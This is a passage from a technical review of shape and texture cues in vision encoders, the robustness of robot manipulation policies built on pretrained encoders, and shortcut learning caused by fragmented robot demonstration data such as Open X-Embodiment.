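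The same ResNet-50 architecture relied on different cues when trained on other kinds of images. Networks trained on satellite and aerial photographs depended much more on texture, and networks trained on medical images depended more on colour. Fields and residential areas look like textures from above, and colour often matters for a diagnosis. Because the training task influences which cues a network needs, the cues an encoder relies on for ImageNet may change when a policy fine-tunes it on tabletop scenes.

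### How far the suppression results reach

The filter removes less of the texture than the shuffle removes of the shape. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each remains, using local contrast and fine detail as a proxy for texture and the agreement of edges with the original image as a proxy for shape. At almost the same setting as in the experiment, the bilateral filter left 52 per cent of the texture and 80 per cent of the shape. The finer shuffle left all of the texture but only 18 per cent of the shape. The network that reached 80 per cent accuracy "without texture" was therefore tested on images that kept about half their texture, and some of its drop in accuracy may come from the missing shape.

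A rough correction is to divide each loss of accuracy by the share of the cue removed:

$$\text{texture: } \frac{0.205}{0.479} \approx 0.43, \qquad \text{local shape: } \frac{0.724}{0.824} \approx 0.88.$$

Removing local shape lowers accuracy about 3.5 times as much as removing texture before the correction, and about twice as much after it. The correction assumes that accuracy falls in proportion to the amount removed, which may be wrong. Stronger smoothing would not settle the question, because it also removes more shape. Gaussian blur, for example, removed 65 per cent of the texture but also 34 per cent of the shape.

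Shuffling also creates straight edges, at the borders between patches, that no photograph in the training set contains. A network could fail because of these edges rather than because it needs the original arrangement. The patches still hold a lot of information. In the study by Geirhos and colleagues, a network limited to patches of 33 by 33 pixels had the right ImageNet class among its top five guesses 86.4 per cent of the time. These patches are slightly smaller than those in the 6 by 6 shuffle, so a network trained to use them could in principle tolerate the shuffle well. The modern ResNet-50 may score higher partly because of training on similarly damaged images, since some augmentation methods cut blocks out of the training images.

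The choice of photographs and categories also affects the results. Burgert and colleagues mostly selected photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with the greatest confidence, and the 16 broad categories rarely require fine distinctions. In a test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, average relative accuracy was 62 per cent after smoothing and 24 per cent after the finer shuffle. Texture therefore mattered more when the network had to distinguish similar classes, such as breeds of dog, but 88 per cent of the classes still depended more on local shape.

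### A revised test of preference

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) re-examine how preference is measured and find that many cue-conflict images are hard to recognise by either cue. When people named the texture in these images, their agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Networks also did poorly when they could choose from all 1,000 classes. The convolutional networks named the right shape for 4 per cent of the images on average and the right texture for 21 per cent.

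Kim and colleagues also object that shape bias is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. In Hermann and colleagues' results, for example, a ResNet-50 trained to detect how an image had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3 per cent, compared with 21.9 per cent when trained on labels. The difference came mostly from worse recognition of texture. The share of images classified by texture fell from 48.2 to 29.8 per cent, while the share classified by shape rose only from 13.5 to 14.2 per cent.

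Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows the two cues in separate images. It has ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral, with 300 images in each. The network ranks all its labels for every image. If the correct label for image $i$ has rank $r_i$, the sensitivity to a cue is the average of the reciprocal ranks over the $N$ images for that cue:

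$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}.$$

A correct label ranked second counts for 1/2, and one ranked hundredth counts for 1/100. Texture preference is the texture sensitivity divided by the sum of both sensitivities. A standard ResNet-50 scores 0.49, which means it has almost no preference, whereas the old test gives 0.77.

Errors in the old test do not explain the whole gap, because the two tests measure different things. The new test never puts shape and texture in conflict, so a network could recognise pure shapes and pure textures equally well and still follow the texture when the two conflict. The ratio also depends on how recognisable the chosen images are. The convolutional networks averaged 63 per cent accuracy on the texture images and 46 per cent on the shape images, so the result for one ResNet-50 does not mean that such networks generally treat the two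 cues equally.

To validate the new test, Kim and colleagues checked whether the scores changed as expected across 32 versions of ResNet-50 trained with different methods. For example, they expected adversarial training, which makes a network resistant to tiny deliberate changes in the image, to leave the preference for shape unchanged. The old test showed a clear increase in that preference, but the new test did not. This result supports the new test only if the expectation is right, but a separate experiment with a different kind of image supports that expectation.

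### Recognising objects by the arrangement of their parts

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square patches. The patches might show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. The generator refines both arrangements together, so each looks like a complete object. Because both pictures contain the same patches, a network that only counts local patterns cannot tell them apart.

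The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which a network classifies both objects correctly. A network therefore cannot raise its score just by becoming worse at texture, as it can with shape bias. There are nine categories, so random guessing would get one pair in 81 right. Networks limited to small patches scored near chance, so it is unlikely that the others succeeded by using cues at the patch borders.

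Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models and found large differences in configural score between networks with similar ImageNet accuracy. A vision transformer trained on labels scored 23.6 per cent and a SigLIP transformer of the same size scored 77.8, although their ImageNet accuracies were 76.4 and 75.0 per cent. The best models were DINOv2 models and models trained on images with text, which approached human performance. Stylised training and adversarial training both raised shape bias considerably but hardly changed the configural score. Across all models, shape bias and the configural score had a correlation of 0.64, so one explains only about 41 per cent of the variation in the other.

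They then restricted attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different patches, in the middle layers of a DINOv2 model. The configural score fell sharply when each patch could draw only on patches at most two steps away, but hardly changed when each could draw only on more distant ones. The model therefore recognised these pictures by relating distant parts of the image.

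OpenVLA uses SigLIP and DINOv2, so the low shape bias of a 2018 ResNet-50 is poor evidence about how such a policy processes images. Kim and colleagues also found that every model they tested from DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, was biased towards shape. Features that favor shape can still depend on texture, however. In both families, models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture.

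### Preference and dependence in a robot policy

The cue-conflict test measures a preference: which cue wins when two disagree. Suppression measures dependence: how much performance a network loses when one cue is missing and the rest of the image remains. A network can have a strong preference for a cue without depending on it. Suppose a classifier computes

$$f = 0.3\,s + 0.7\,t,$$

where $s$ is the evidence from shape and $t$ the evidence from texture. Each is 1 when it supports the right class, −1 when it supports the wrong one and 0 when it is absent, and the answer is right if $f$ is positive.

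| Image | $s$ | $t$ | $f$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | right |
| Texture of the other class | 1 | −1 | −0.4 | follows texture |
| Texture removed | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | right |
| Shape removed | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | right |

This classifier follows the texture in every conflict, so its shape bias is zero, but removing the texture does not reduce its accuracy. With the shape intact, it is right whenever $0.3 + 0.7t > 0$, or $t$ is above about −0.43, so it fails only if the new texture points fairly strongly to the wrong class.

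Changing the tablecloth or lighting in a robot's scene is usually more like removing texture than putting it in conflict with shape, because the new appearance was not paired with a different action in the demonstrations. The background changes in LIBERO-Plus are mostly of this kind. Dependence is therefore a better guide than preference to a policy's robustness under such changes. Preference matters when the training data link appearance to particular tasks and the test breaks that link, as with the camera views in the two-bag experiment.

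Removing a texture is a milder change than replacing it. Smoothing an image or converting it to greyscale removes information, whereas an unfamiliar pattern can shift the features in directions the policy never encountered in training. A network that tolerates the bilateral filter may therefore still fail on a striped tablecloth.

All these tests also score object recognition, usually from a classifier's output, whereas a policy uses the features beneath that output and must locate objects. Hermann and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the frozen features of texture-biased networks to identify the shape or the texture in images where the two conflicted. Using the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, they recovered the shape 77.9 per cent of the time and the texture 65.6 per cent. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2 per cent for shape and 80.9 per cent for texture, and shape accuracy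 fell once the network had averaged its features over the image. A policy that reads the features before this averaging can use shape information that the classifier's output hardly reflects, so an encoder's shape bias need not predict the success of a policy built on it. To measure how much the policy itself depends on texture, researchers would have to change the textures in its camera images and record how often it still completes the task.

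## The view that the pretrained encoder is at fault

Several research groups have changed the textures and lighting in a robot's scene and counted how often its policy still completed the task. Some attribute the failures to the pretrained encoder. Pretraining fixes how strongly each cue appears in a frozen encoder's features, so a policy may inherit a sensitivity to appearance that its own training does not remove.

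Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers: the position $p$ of a mug, which averages zero over the demonstrations, and the brightness $l$ of the scene. The right action equals $p$, and the policy computes

$$a = w_p\,p + w_l\,l + b.$$

All the demonstrations have the same lighting, which the encoder represents as $l = 1$. The policy fits them perfectly whenever $w_p = 1$ and $w_l + b = 0$, so nothing in the demonstrations pushes $w_l$ to zero. If training starts from $w_l = 0.3$ and $b = 0$, gradient descent lowers both by the same amount and stops at $w_l = 0.15$ and $b = -0.15$. Under a brighter lamp that raises $l$ to 3, the action is wrong by $0.15 \times 3 - 0.15 = 0.3$. If the encoder instead represented the same lamp as $l = 1.2$, the error would be only 0.03.

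Both cases use the same demonstrations and training method, so the tenfold difference comes from the encoder. Brightness is not a shortcut here, because it never varies in training and so cannot predict anything.

If the encoder is at fault, policies that differ only in their encoder should differ in how much performance they lose when appearance changes. The same encoders should also do well across different robots, tasks and training methods.

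### Fifteen encoders under changed light, texture and clutter

Early results with pretrained encoders were encouraging. In *The (Un)Surprising Effectiveness of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Control*, Parisi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) reported that policies using features from encoders trained only on standard image datasets could match or beat policies that received the simulator's exact state.

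Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, tested whether such features also help when the scene changes. They compared 15 encoders on ten simulated tasks, such as opening a microwave and hammering a nail. For each encoder and task, they trained a small network on the frozen features using ten demonstrations, with two camera angles and three random seeds, which gave 60 policies per encoder. They then tested every policy, without further training, under ten shifts that changed the lighting or textures or added one, three or nine distracting objects. They ran 9,000 evaluations in total.

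Four of the encoders (R3M, VIP and two versions of MVP) were made for manipulation or control. R3M and VIP comfortably beat the standard encoders in the training conditions, but under the shifts the best of the four ranked only seventh. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet with DINO did better than R3M, VIP and MVP under every kind of shift except distractors in one of the two simulators. The smaller MVP model's average success rate fell from 39.86 per cent to 6.63 per cent.

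This result was surprising because the manipulation encoders were trained on more images, and more relevant ones. R3M and VIP used 4.3 million frames of first-person video, whereas ImageNet has 1.2 million photographs. Burns and colleagues suggest that data augmentation mattered more than whether the training used labels. DINO was trained on images with altered colours, blur and several crops, while R3M and VIP used only random crops and MVP used no augmentation. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith similarly found that augmentation had by far the largest effect on a classifier's shape bias.

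Augmentation cannot be the whole explanation, because a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels with only cropping and flipping also outperformed R3M and MVP under the shifts. Architecture may have contributed, since R3M and VIP are ResNets. In two of three matched pairs, the vision transformer was much more robust than a ResNet with the same training, and in the third they performed about equally. A larger pretraining set did not guarantee robustness, since DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images, did worse than the original DINO both before and after the shifts.

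### Attention to objects as a predictor of robustness

Burns and colleagues then looked for a property of the encoder that would predict how robust its policies were to the shifts. ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor for vision transformers. Shape bias, measured with the cue-conflict test, correlated with robustness among the ResNets but hardly at all among the transformers. For the transformers, the best predictor was how closely their attention matched the outlines of objects.

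A vision transformer builds a summary vector, called the class token, by drawing on the image patches with different weights. The attention map shows these weights. Some transformers give most of the weight to the patches that contain an object, although nobody trained them to find its outline, which is why Burns and colleagues call this ability emergent segmentation. They measured it on photographs with labelled objects. If $A$ is the region that the attention map picks out and $B$ is the labelled object, the Jaccard index is

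$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If each region covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the index is 50/150, or 0.33. A perfect match scores 1. Models with a higher index had more robust policies, and those with the highest index also kept the highest success rates as the number of distractors grew. This makes sense if the policy takes the class token as input. Patches with little weight contribute little to that token, so a new tablecloth should change it less.

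The evidence for these correlations comes from few models. Measuring shape bias requires a classifier on top of the features, and suitable classifiers existed for only three of the ResNets and seven of the transformers. Three models in random order would match any given ranking one time in six, so the result for ResNets shows very little. The two measures are also hard to compare among the transformers, because the Jaccard analysis covers all ten, while the shape-bias analysis leaves out the MVP model that fell to 6.63 per cent. With so few models, one extreme result can change a correlation considerably.

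The correlations also do not show that attention to objects causes robustness. The 15 encoders differ in training data, objective, augmentation and size. DINO and MoCo-v3, which learns by matching altered versions of the same photograph, both combine object-focused attention with strong augmentation, so the augmentation could have produced both the attention pattern and the robustness. A causal test would change one encoder's attention pattern and keep everything else fixed.

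*RoboMP-DINOv2* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It adapts DINOv2 to use object masks as guidance while still processing the whole scene. In seven simulated settings with unfamiliar spatial arrangements, policies with the adapted encoder succeeded 60.7 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50.7 per cent for those with standard DINOv2. This suggests that directing an encoder towards objects can help, but the test concerned placement rather than appearance, and the masks also gave the adapted encoder extra information.

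Burns and colleagues checked their prediction on a real two-armed robot that had to pick up a screwdriver. They trained policies on 50 demonstrations and tested each encoder in ten trials with light from a new direction. The MoCo-v3 policy succeeded in four trials and the MVP policy in none. If the two encoders were equally good, one of them would still get all four successes by chance about 9 per cent of the time.

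The screwdriver was also in a new position, so the test does not isolate appearance. MVP's policy failed to locate it, whereas MoCo-v3's usually found it but often grasped it poorly. Policy training also started from the pretrained weights, which suggests that the encoders did not stay frozen. The result therefore supports choosing MoCo-v3 for this task more than it supports the claim that frozen features pass their weaknesses on to the policy.

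### Background cues and frames that look alike

In *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short* (2025), Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues give a more specific account of how features mislead a policy. They trained policies on 14 frozen encoders for ten simulated tasks, with 25 demonstrations of each. A policy usually receives one vector that summarises the whole image. Tsagkas and colleagues argue that this vector includes irrelevant details such as the texture of the table, and that the policy overfits to them. Small errors in its actions then accumulate as the robot moves.

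The researchers also tested a real arm that had to push a cube into a marked outline. The policy used the class token of a frozen DINO encoder and learned from 20 demonstrations. It succeeded in four of five trials under the original conditions, but in none of eight when they added objects, changed the lighting or put something on the cube. In several trials its movements looked random.

This failure weakens the case that emergent segmentation alone explains robustness. DINO is known for object-focused attention, and Burns and colleagues found it more robust than the encoders made for manipulation, but the policy using it still failed on this task. However, eight trials with one encoder are too few to overturn a correlation found across ten encoders.

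Tsagkas and colleagues also found a problem unrelated to changes in appearance. Frozen encoders gave nearly identical features to some frames that required different actions. For example, when a gripper descends to pick up a block and then rises with it, the images before and after the grasp look almost the same, but the right actions are opposite. Adding a code for the current time step raised the average success rate across the 14 encoders from about 56 to 63 per cent in the original scenes.

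R3M and VIP, whose pretraining used the order of video frames, also improved when the policy received the time step, VIP by about 15 points. Three encoders that process several video frames at once averaged between 18.8 and 56.9 per cent without the time step. Some failures of frozen features therefore come from missing information about the robot's progress, and making the encoder less sensitive to texture would not fix them.

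### Frozen encoders compared with end-to-end training

Another way to test the view is to replace the frozen encoder with one trained on the task. Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Extractor or Decision Maker*, compared four frozen encoders with a ResNet-18 that they trained from random weights, end to end with the rest of the policy. They tested each encoder with four kinds of policy network on four simulated tasks, with 200 demonstrations per task. On average, the frozen encoders performed 42 per cent worse.

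| Encoder | Pushing a T-shaped block | Moving a can | Stacking blocks | Fitting a square nut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ResNet-18, frozen | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| R3M, frozen | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| MVP, frozen | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| VIP, frozen | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| ResNet-18, end to end | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.75 |

Over the four tasks, the frozen encoders average 0.47, or 0.58 without VIP, while the end-to-end encoder averages 0.86. The gap also depends on the task, and the frozen ImageNet encoder came close to end-to-end training on the can task. The camera images were less than 100 pixels wide before the researchers enlarged them, which may have put encoders pretrained on sharp photographs at a disadvantage.

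To explain the gap, Wang and colleagues paired tasks that showed the same objects but required different actions. They trained an encoder end to end on the first task, then froze it and trained a new policy on it for the second. In a real pick-and-place task, a diffusion policy succeeded every time with an encoder trained for that task and never with one trained only to reach for the ball. Because both encoders had learned from similar scenes, Wang and colleagues conclude that an end-to-end encoder learns to pick out what matters for a particular action.

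Fine-tuning recovered most of the difference. With a simple behaviour cloning policy on three of the tasks, pretrained encoders averaged 0.26 when frozen and 0.61 when fine-tuned, against 0.68 for end-to-end training. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) also found that frozen encoders did poorly on the square-nut task, and that the best results came from fine-tuning a pretrained encoder at a tenth of the policy's learning rate. With CLIP, this gave a success rate of 98 per cent after 50 passes through the data.

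These comparisons show that freezing an encoder can greatly reduce in-distribution success. The test scenes looked like the training scenes, so the comparisons don't show whether frozen encoders make policies more sensitive to appearance. End-to-end training could even increase that sensitivity, as fine-tuning sometimes does.

Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues (2024) compared encoders in scenes with changing appearance. Their benchmark, *DMC-VB*, covers simulated walking, running and maze navigation, with a million recorded steps in each dataset. In the walking and running tasks, the hardest setting adds a video background, a moving camera and changes to the robot's colour. They pretrained encoders in several ways, such as reconstructing the image or inferring the action between two frames, and then froze them. They also tested a pretrained DINO encoder. Overall, none of the pretrained encoders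 helped, and plain behaviour cloning with an encoder trained end to end performed best.

Policies that received the exact state of the simulation, such as the robot's joint positions, did much better than those that received images. Both learned from the same demonstrations, so the difference comes from the difficulty of extracting the state from images. End-to-end encoders had this difficulty too, so pretraining is not the only cause. Pretraining helped when expert demonstrations were scarce and the encoder could learn from a larger set of mixed-quality demonstrations. But the distractors appeared in both training and testing, so the benchmark measures only how well a policy learns to ignore changes it has already seen.

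### Newer encoders and vision-language backbones

The encoders in these studies are mostly older than those in current policies. *HIVE-Bench* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 encoders, including DINOv3, SigLIP 2 and three vision-language models, on 24 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. Every encoder supplied its patch features to the same kind of policy network. The table gives success rates in per cent for some of the frozen encoders on the benchmark's two halves, RoboCasa and RoboTwin.

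| Encoder | Main source of training | RoboCasa | RoboTwin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | images alone | 32.3 | 49.4 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 31.2 | 30.4 |
| CLIP | images and captions | 11.4 | 21.3 |
| SigLIP | images and captions | 13.7 | 28.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | images and captions | 29.1 | 44.2 |
| VC-1 | masked images, chosen for robotics | 28.4 | 25.1 |
| VGGT-Ω | 3D geometry | 35.4 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | vision-language model | 19.6 | 51.4 |
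| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Qwen3-VL adapted for robots | 25.2 | 53.2 |

Relevant pretraining data again gave no consistent advantage in this larger set. VC-1, an encoder made for robots, ranked seventh on RoboCasa but only sixteenth on RoboTwin. Adapting Qwen3-VL for robots, however, raised its score in both halves. Newer encoders were not always better. SigLIP 2 far outperformed SigLIP, but DINOv3 scored 19 points below DINOv2 on RoboTwin.

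Fine-tuning improved all five encoders that Liang and colleagues adapted, and their ranking on RoboTwin stayed the same. The choice of encoder can therefore still matter after fine-tuning. But the gains varied widely. VGGT-Ω rose from 50.0 to 76.1 per cent on RoboTwin, while DINOv2 gained only about two points.

Liang and colleagues also looked for measurements that could predict success without a robot trial, but found none reliable enough to replace one. Recognition, depth and correspondence scores did not predict success reliably across settings. One of the best predictors was how well a small model could infer the robot's movement from the features, but it failed to identify the best encoder. This casts some doubt on the search for a single predictor such as the Jaccard index, although the study did not repeat Burns and colleagues' analysis. RoboTwin's scenes vary in clutter, lighting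 and texture, but the benchmark does not train policies on one appearance and test them on another.

Smaller comparisons do not settle the question either. *DINOv3-Diffusion Policy* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned DINOv3 beat a ResNet-18 by 0.90 to 0.80 on the can task, while a fine-tuned ResNet-18 achieved perfect test performance on the square nut. These tests again measured ordinary task success. The evidence on DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 therefore shows more about how well policies learn from their features than about how those policies respond to a new appearance.

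### When the ranking depends on the policy

The main objection to this view is that the same encoder can do well or badly depending on how researchers train and test the policy. In *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control, Not All Policy Learning Methods*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared 14 frozen encoders on 21 tasks in three simulators. They trained policies with reinforcement learning, behaviour cloning and a third method that rewards the robot when its camera images become similar to an expert's, as measured by the encoder's features. The ranking of the encoders changed substantially with the training method.

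With reinforcement learning, CLIP was among the best encoders in one simulator and the worst in another. But much of this variation was noise. When Hu and colleagues reran the experiment in the same simulator with different random seeds, R3M's success rate varied by about 25 percentage points. They concluded that reinforcement learning is a poor way to compare encoders and recommended the other two methods.

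Behaviour cloning gave more consistent results, which weakens the objection for the policies discussed here. R3M was the best encoder over all 21 tasks, although none was best in all three simulators. VICRegL, which was trained only on ImageNet, came close behind. R3M's lead also fits the results of Burns and colleagues, who found that it performed well in the training conditions but much less well after the scene changed. Encoders therefore need to be ranked for robustness separately from ordinary success.

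Results for DINOv2 vary widely between studies that use diffusion policies. In *Bootstrap Dynamic-Aware 3D Visual Representation for Scalable Robot Learning* (2025), a frozen DINOv2 reached only 25.9 per cent on tasks from Meta-World, a common simulated benchmark. In *H3DP* (2025), replacing the usual encoder with DINOv2 raised the average on six Meta-World tasks from 58.0 to 63.8 per cent. Differences in tasks and training could explain the gap, so neither figure reflects DINOv2 alone.

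The amount of robot data can matter as much as the encoder. On RoboCasa, Liang and colleagues found a 24-point gap between the best and worst of their 20 frozen encoders. Increasing the demonstrations from 50 to 1,000 per task raised success by 24 to 28 points for the encoders they tested this way. On RoboTwin, SigLIP 2 overtook DINOv3 as the number of demonstrations grew, so which encoder does better can also depend on the amount of data.

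A policy's success also depends on how it reads the encoder's features. When Liang and colleagues averaged all the patches in each view into one vector, DINOv2's success on RoboCasa fell from 32.3 to 9.9 per cent and DINOv3's from 31.2 to 6.4. In the cube-pushing experiment, Tsagkas and colleagues kept the DINO encoder frozen but added an attentive readout, which learns how much weight to give each patch. The policy then succeeded in all eight of the changed scenes where it had failed before.

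The frozen features therefore contained enough information for the task, but the original policy had not used it. In simulation, the attentive readout helped most with encoders trained on masked images. MVP was trained this way, so its poor results in Burns and colleagues' study may partly reflect how the policies read its features. However, the readout did not help with CLIP or a vision transformer trained on labels, so the encoder still limits what a better readout can achieve.

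## The view that the robot data are at fault

When two cues are perfectly correlated in the demonstrations, a better encoder cannot determine which one the policy learns to follow. If each task is demonstrated only in its own kitchen, the policy can identify the task from the kitchen as well as from the instruction, and it can use this shortcut with any encoder that captures the differences between kitchens. A more capable encoder may even make the problem worse, because it makes kitchens easier to tell apart. On this view, researchers should change what the demonstrations contain.

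A policy can infer much about its task from the scene. In *LangForce* (2026), a VLA trained without instructions succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time on 24 RoboCasa tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for the version trained with them. The test scenes closely resembled the training scenes, so the image was nearly enough to identify the task. As with the two-bag data, more demonstrations of the same kind would not help. *PerturBot* (2026) makes the same point about VLAs in general.

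### Causal confusion in earlier imitation learning

The problem is older than VLAs. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. It reproduces the recorded actions well but drives badly, because the light is an effect of braking, not a cause. The same network drives well with the dashboard masked.

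In one experiment, policies for simple control tasks and Atari games were given an extra input, the expert's previous action. In the games, it appeared as a small digit on the screen. Policies with this input needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward as policies without it, or never caught up. In Pong, the policy that saw the digit predicted the expert's actions better in held-out demonstrations but scored lower when it played. The held-out demonstrations contained the same correlation between the expert's previous and next actions as the training set.

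As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that could act on any subset of its $n$ input factors, which gives $2^n$ candidate policies. They ran candidates in the environment and used the rewards to work out which factors mattered. This took tens of episodes on two control tasks. But they had added the misleading input themselves, and most of the tasks had few factors. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) dealt only with the previous action and needed no trials in the environment. *GABRIL* (2025) used records of where people look to steer a policy towards the relevant parts of the image.

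### Fragmentation in Open X-Embodiment

Xing and colleagues looked for the conditions that produce shortcuts in Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a collection of more than a million robot episodes that many groups use for pretraining. They analysed 27 of its sub-datasets, which different groups had collected independently with different robots and scenes. They passed the first frame of each episode through DINOv2 and SigLIP, joined the features and scaled them to unit length. For two frames $a$ and $b$ drawn from a sub-dataset $D$, they define

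$$S_{\text{diversity}} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{a,b \sim D}\big[e^{-t\lVert a-b\rVert^2}\big]}.$$

If all the frames are identical, the score is 1. With $t = 20$, a pair of frames at a squared distance of 0.1 adds 0.14 to the average in the denominator, and a pair at 0.5 adds only 0.00005. A low score therefore means that many frames are near-duplicates. Disparity uses the same formula, with each pair drawn from two different sub-datasets.

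Every sub-dataset was much less diverse than collections such as ImageNet. Even DROID, which was built for variety, was less diverse by several orders of magnitude. Most of the sub-datasets contain fewer than ten distinct tasks, and only 165 of the 182,158 tasks overlap between sub-datasets. Xing and colleagues call this structure fragmentation, meaning that the data form isolated clusters. Fragmentation also occurs within sub-datasets. In one from Berkeley, the background changed as people moved about, and the tasks changed over the same period.

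These scores depend on the encoders that produced the features. A network pretrained on web images may place all tabletop scenes close together, which would make robot data look less diverse than they are to a policy. The scores also measure how images cluster, but not whether the clusters correlate with particular tasks. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify which correlations policies trained on OXE use. They did find that three such policies, when told to put a spoon on a towel in the Simpler simulator, consistently picked up a coke can. Picking up a coke can is a task that occurs in only one sub-dataset.

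### A formula for two separate sub-datasets

To link fragmentation to shortcuts, Xing and colleagues calculate how strongly the task-relevant factors $u$ and the irrelevant factors $v$ correlate when a dataset has two parts. They use normalised mutual information,

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)},$$

where the entropy $H$ is the uncertainty about a factor in bits and $I$ is the number of bits that one factor reveals about the other. The result is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

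The calculation assumes that the two sub-datasets have equal weight, that $u$ and $v$ are independent within each, and that no value of either factor occurs in both. Seeing $v$ then reveals which sub-dataset an example came from and nothing else about $u$. Two equally likely sources make one bit, so $I(u,v) = 1$. The total entropy of $u$ is the average of its entropies in the two parts, plus the one bit for the source:

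$$H(u) = \frac{H(u_1)+H(u_2)}{2} + 1,$$

and the same holds for $v$. Substituting these gives

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{4}{C+4}, \qquad C = H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2).$$

If each of the four entropies is 1 bit, $C$ is 4 and the result is 4/8, or 0.5. If each is 3 bits, $C$ is 12 and the result is 4/16, or 0.25. The table applies the formula to sub-datasets in which all tasks and all views are equally common.

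| In each sub-dataset | $C$ | $I(u,v)$ | $\bar I(u,v)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task, 1 view (the two-bag data) | 0 | 1 bit | 1 |
| 2 tasks, 2 views | 4 | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| 8 tasks, 8 views | 12 | 1 bit | 0.25 |
| 1 task, 8 views | 6 | 1 bit | 0.4 |

The mutual information is 1 bit in every row, and only the normalised value falls. More tasks help because the view then leaves more uncertainty about which task is correct. With eight tasks per sub-dataset, a policy that knew only the view would choose the right task one time in eight, so training pushes it to use the instruction. In the last row, the normalised value is lower than with two tasks and two views, but the view still determines the task completely. Extra views of a single task can help only by making the shortcut harder to learn, much as Marty and colleagues' networks needed more data before they used a large bank of watermarks.

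A second result covers sub-datasets that share some values. Let $C_{\text{shared}}$ be the proportion of examples whose value also occurs in the other sub-dataset, added up over both factors and both sub-datasets, so that it runs from 0 to 4. Then

$$\bar I(u,v) \le 1 - \frac{C}{C + 4 - C_{\text{shared}}}.$$

The bound falls to zero when the sub-datasets share every value, but the proof works only if the shared values are equally common in both, so sharing a few examples of each is not enough. Suppose one sub-dataset has 90 per cent tissue bags and 90 per cent left-camera views, chosen independently, and the other has 10 per cent of each. The bound is zero because they share every value, but tissue bags appear with the left camera in 41 per cent of all demonstrations, compared with 25 per cent if object and camera were independent.

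### Tests with controlled correlations

Xing and colleagues then created such correlations on purpose in LIBERO's Spatial suite. One set of bowl positions appeared only from one range of camera angles, and another set only from a second range. They swapped the ranges at test time. People watched videos of the trials and scored each for shortcut behaviour: 1 if the robot clearly carried out the task that went with the view, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, whether or not it succeeded.

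They tested a diffusion policy without language input, a small VLA called MiniVLA, and π0. Widening each range of angles or bringing the ranges closer together reduced the shortcut scores of all three. With enough change, each policy went from never completing the instructed task to sometimes completing it, though the shortcut weakened before the policy began to succeed. More bowl positions per sub-dataset also helped the two VLAs but not the diffusion policy, which had no instruction to use instead.

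The researchers had removed LIBERO's second bowl, so a policy that reached for the wrong place was ignoring the only visible bowl as well as the instruction. They kept the centres of the ranges fixed, so widening the ranges also narrowed the gap between them, and the experiment does not fully separate the effect of diversity from that of disparity.

When Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each of the ten tasks its own, MiniVLA's out-of-distribution success fell to zero. The added viewpoints would have raised a diversity score computed from the images alone, but they also made it possible to identify the task from the viewpoint. With two viewpoints and five tasks at each, the viewpoint provides 1 bit of the 3.32 bits needed to identify a task, and the normalised value is $2/(3.32+1) = 0.46$. With one viewpoint per task, it provides all 3.32 bits and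 the value is 1.

### A third object as a bridge

On the real arm, Xing and colleagues tried two ways to repair the two-bag data. One was to record demonstrations with a third object from both cameras. They call these demonstrations bridge data because they connect the two sub-datasets. The other was to use ZeroNVS, a model that generates new views from a single image, to render each camera's images as if from the other camera's position.

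| π0 fine-tuned on | Shortcut score | Out-of-distribution success |
|---|---|---|
| the two original tasks | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| the same, plus a third object from both views | 0 | 0.75 |
| the same, plus synthetic views | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Each of the two swapped pairings was tested ten times, so these success rates correspond to 4, 15 and 11 successes out of 20. The improvement from the third object is too large to put down to chance, but the difference between the two remedies could be due to chance. Bridge data also added demonstrations, and the study had no control group with the same number of extra demonstrations of the original tasks.

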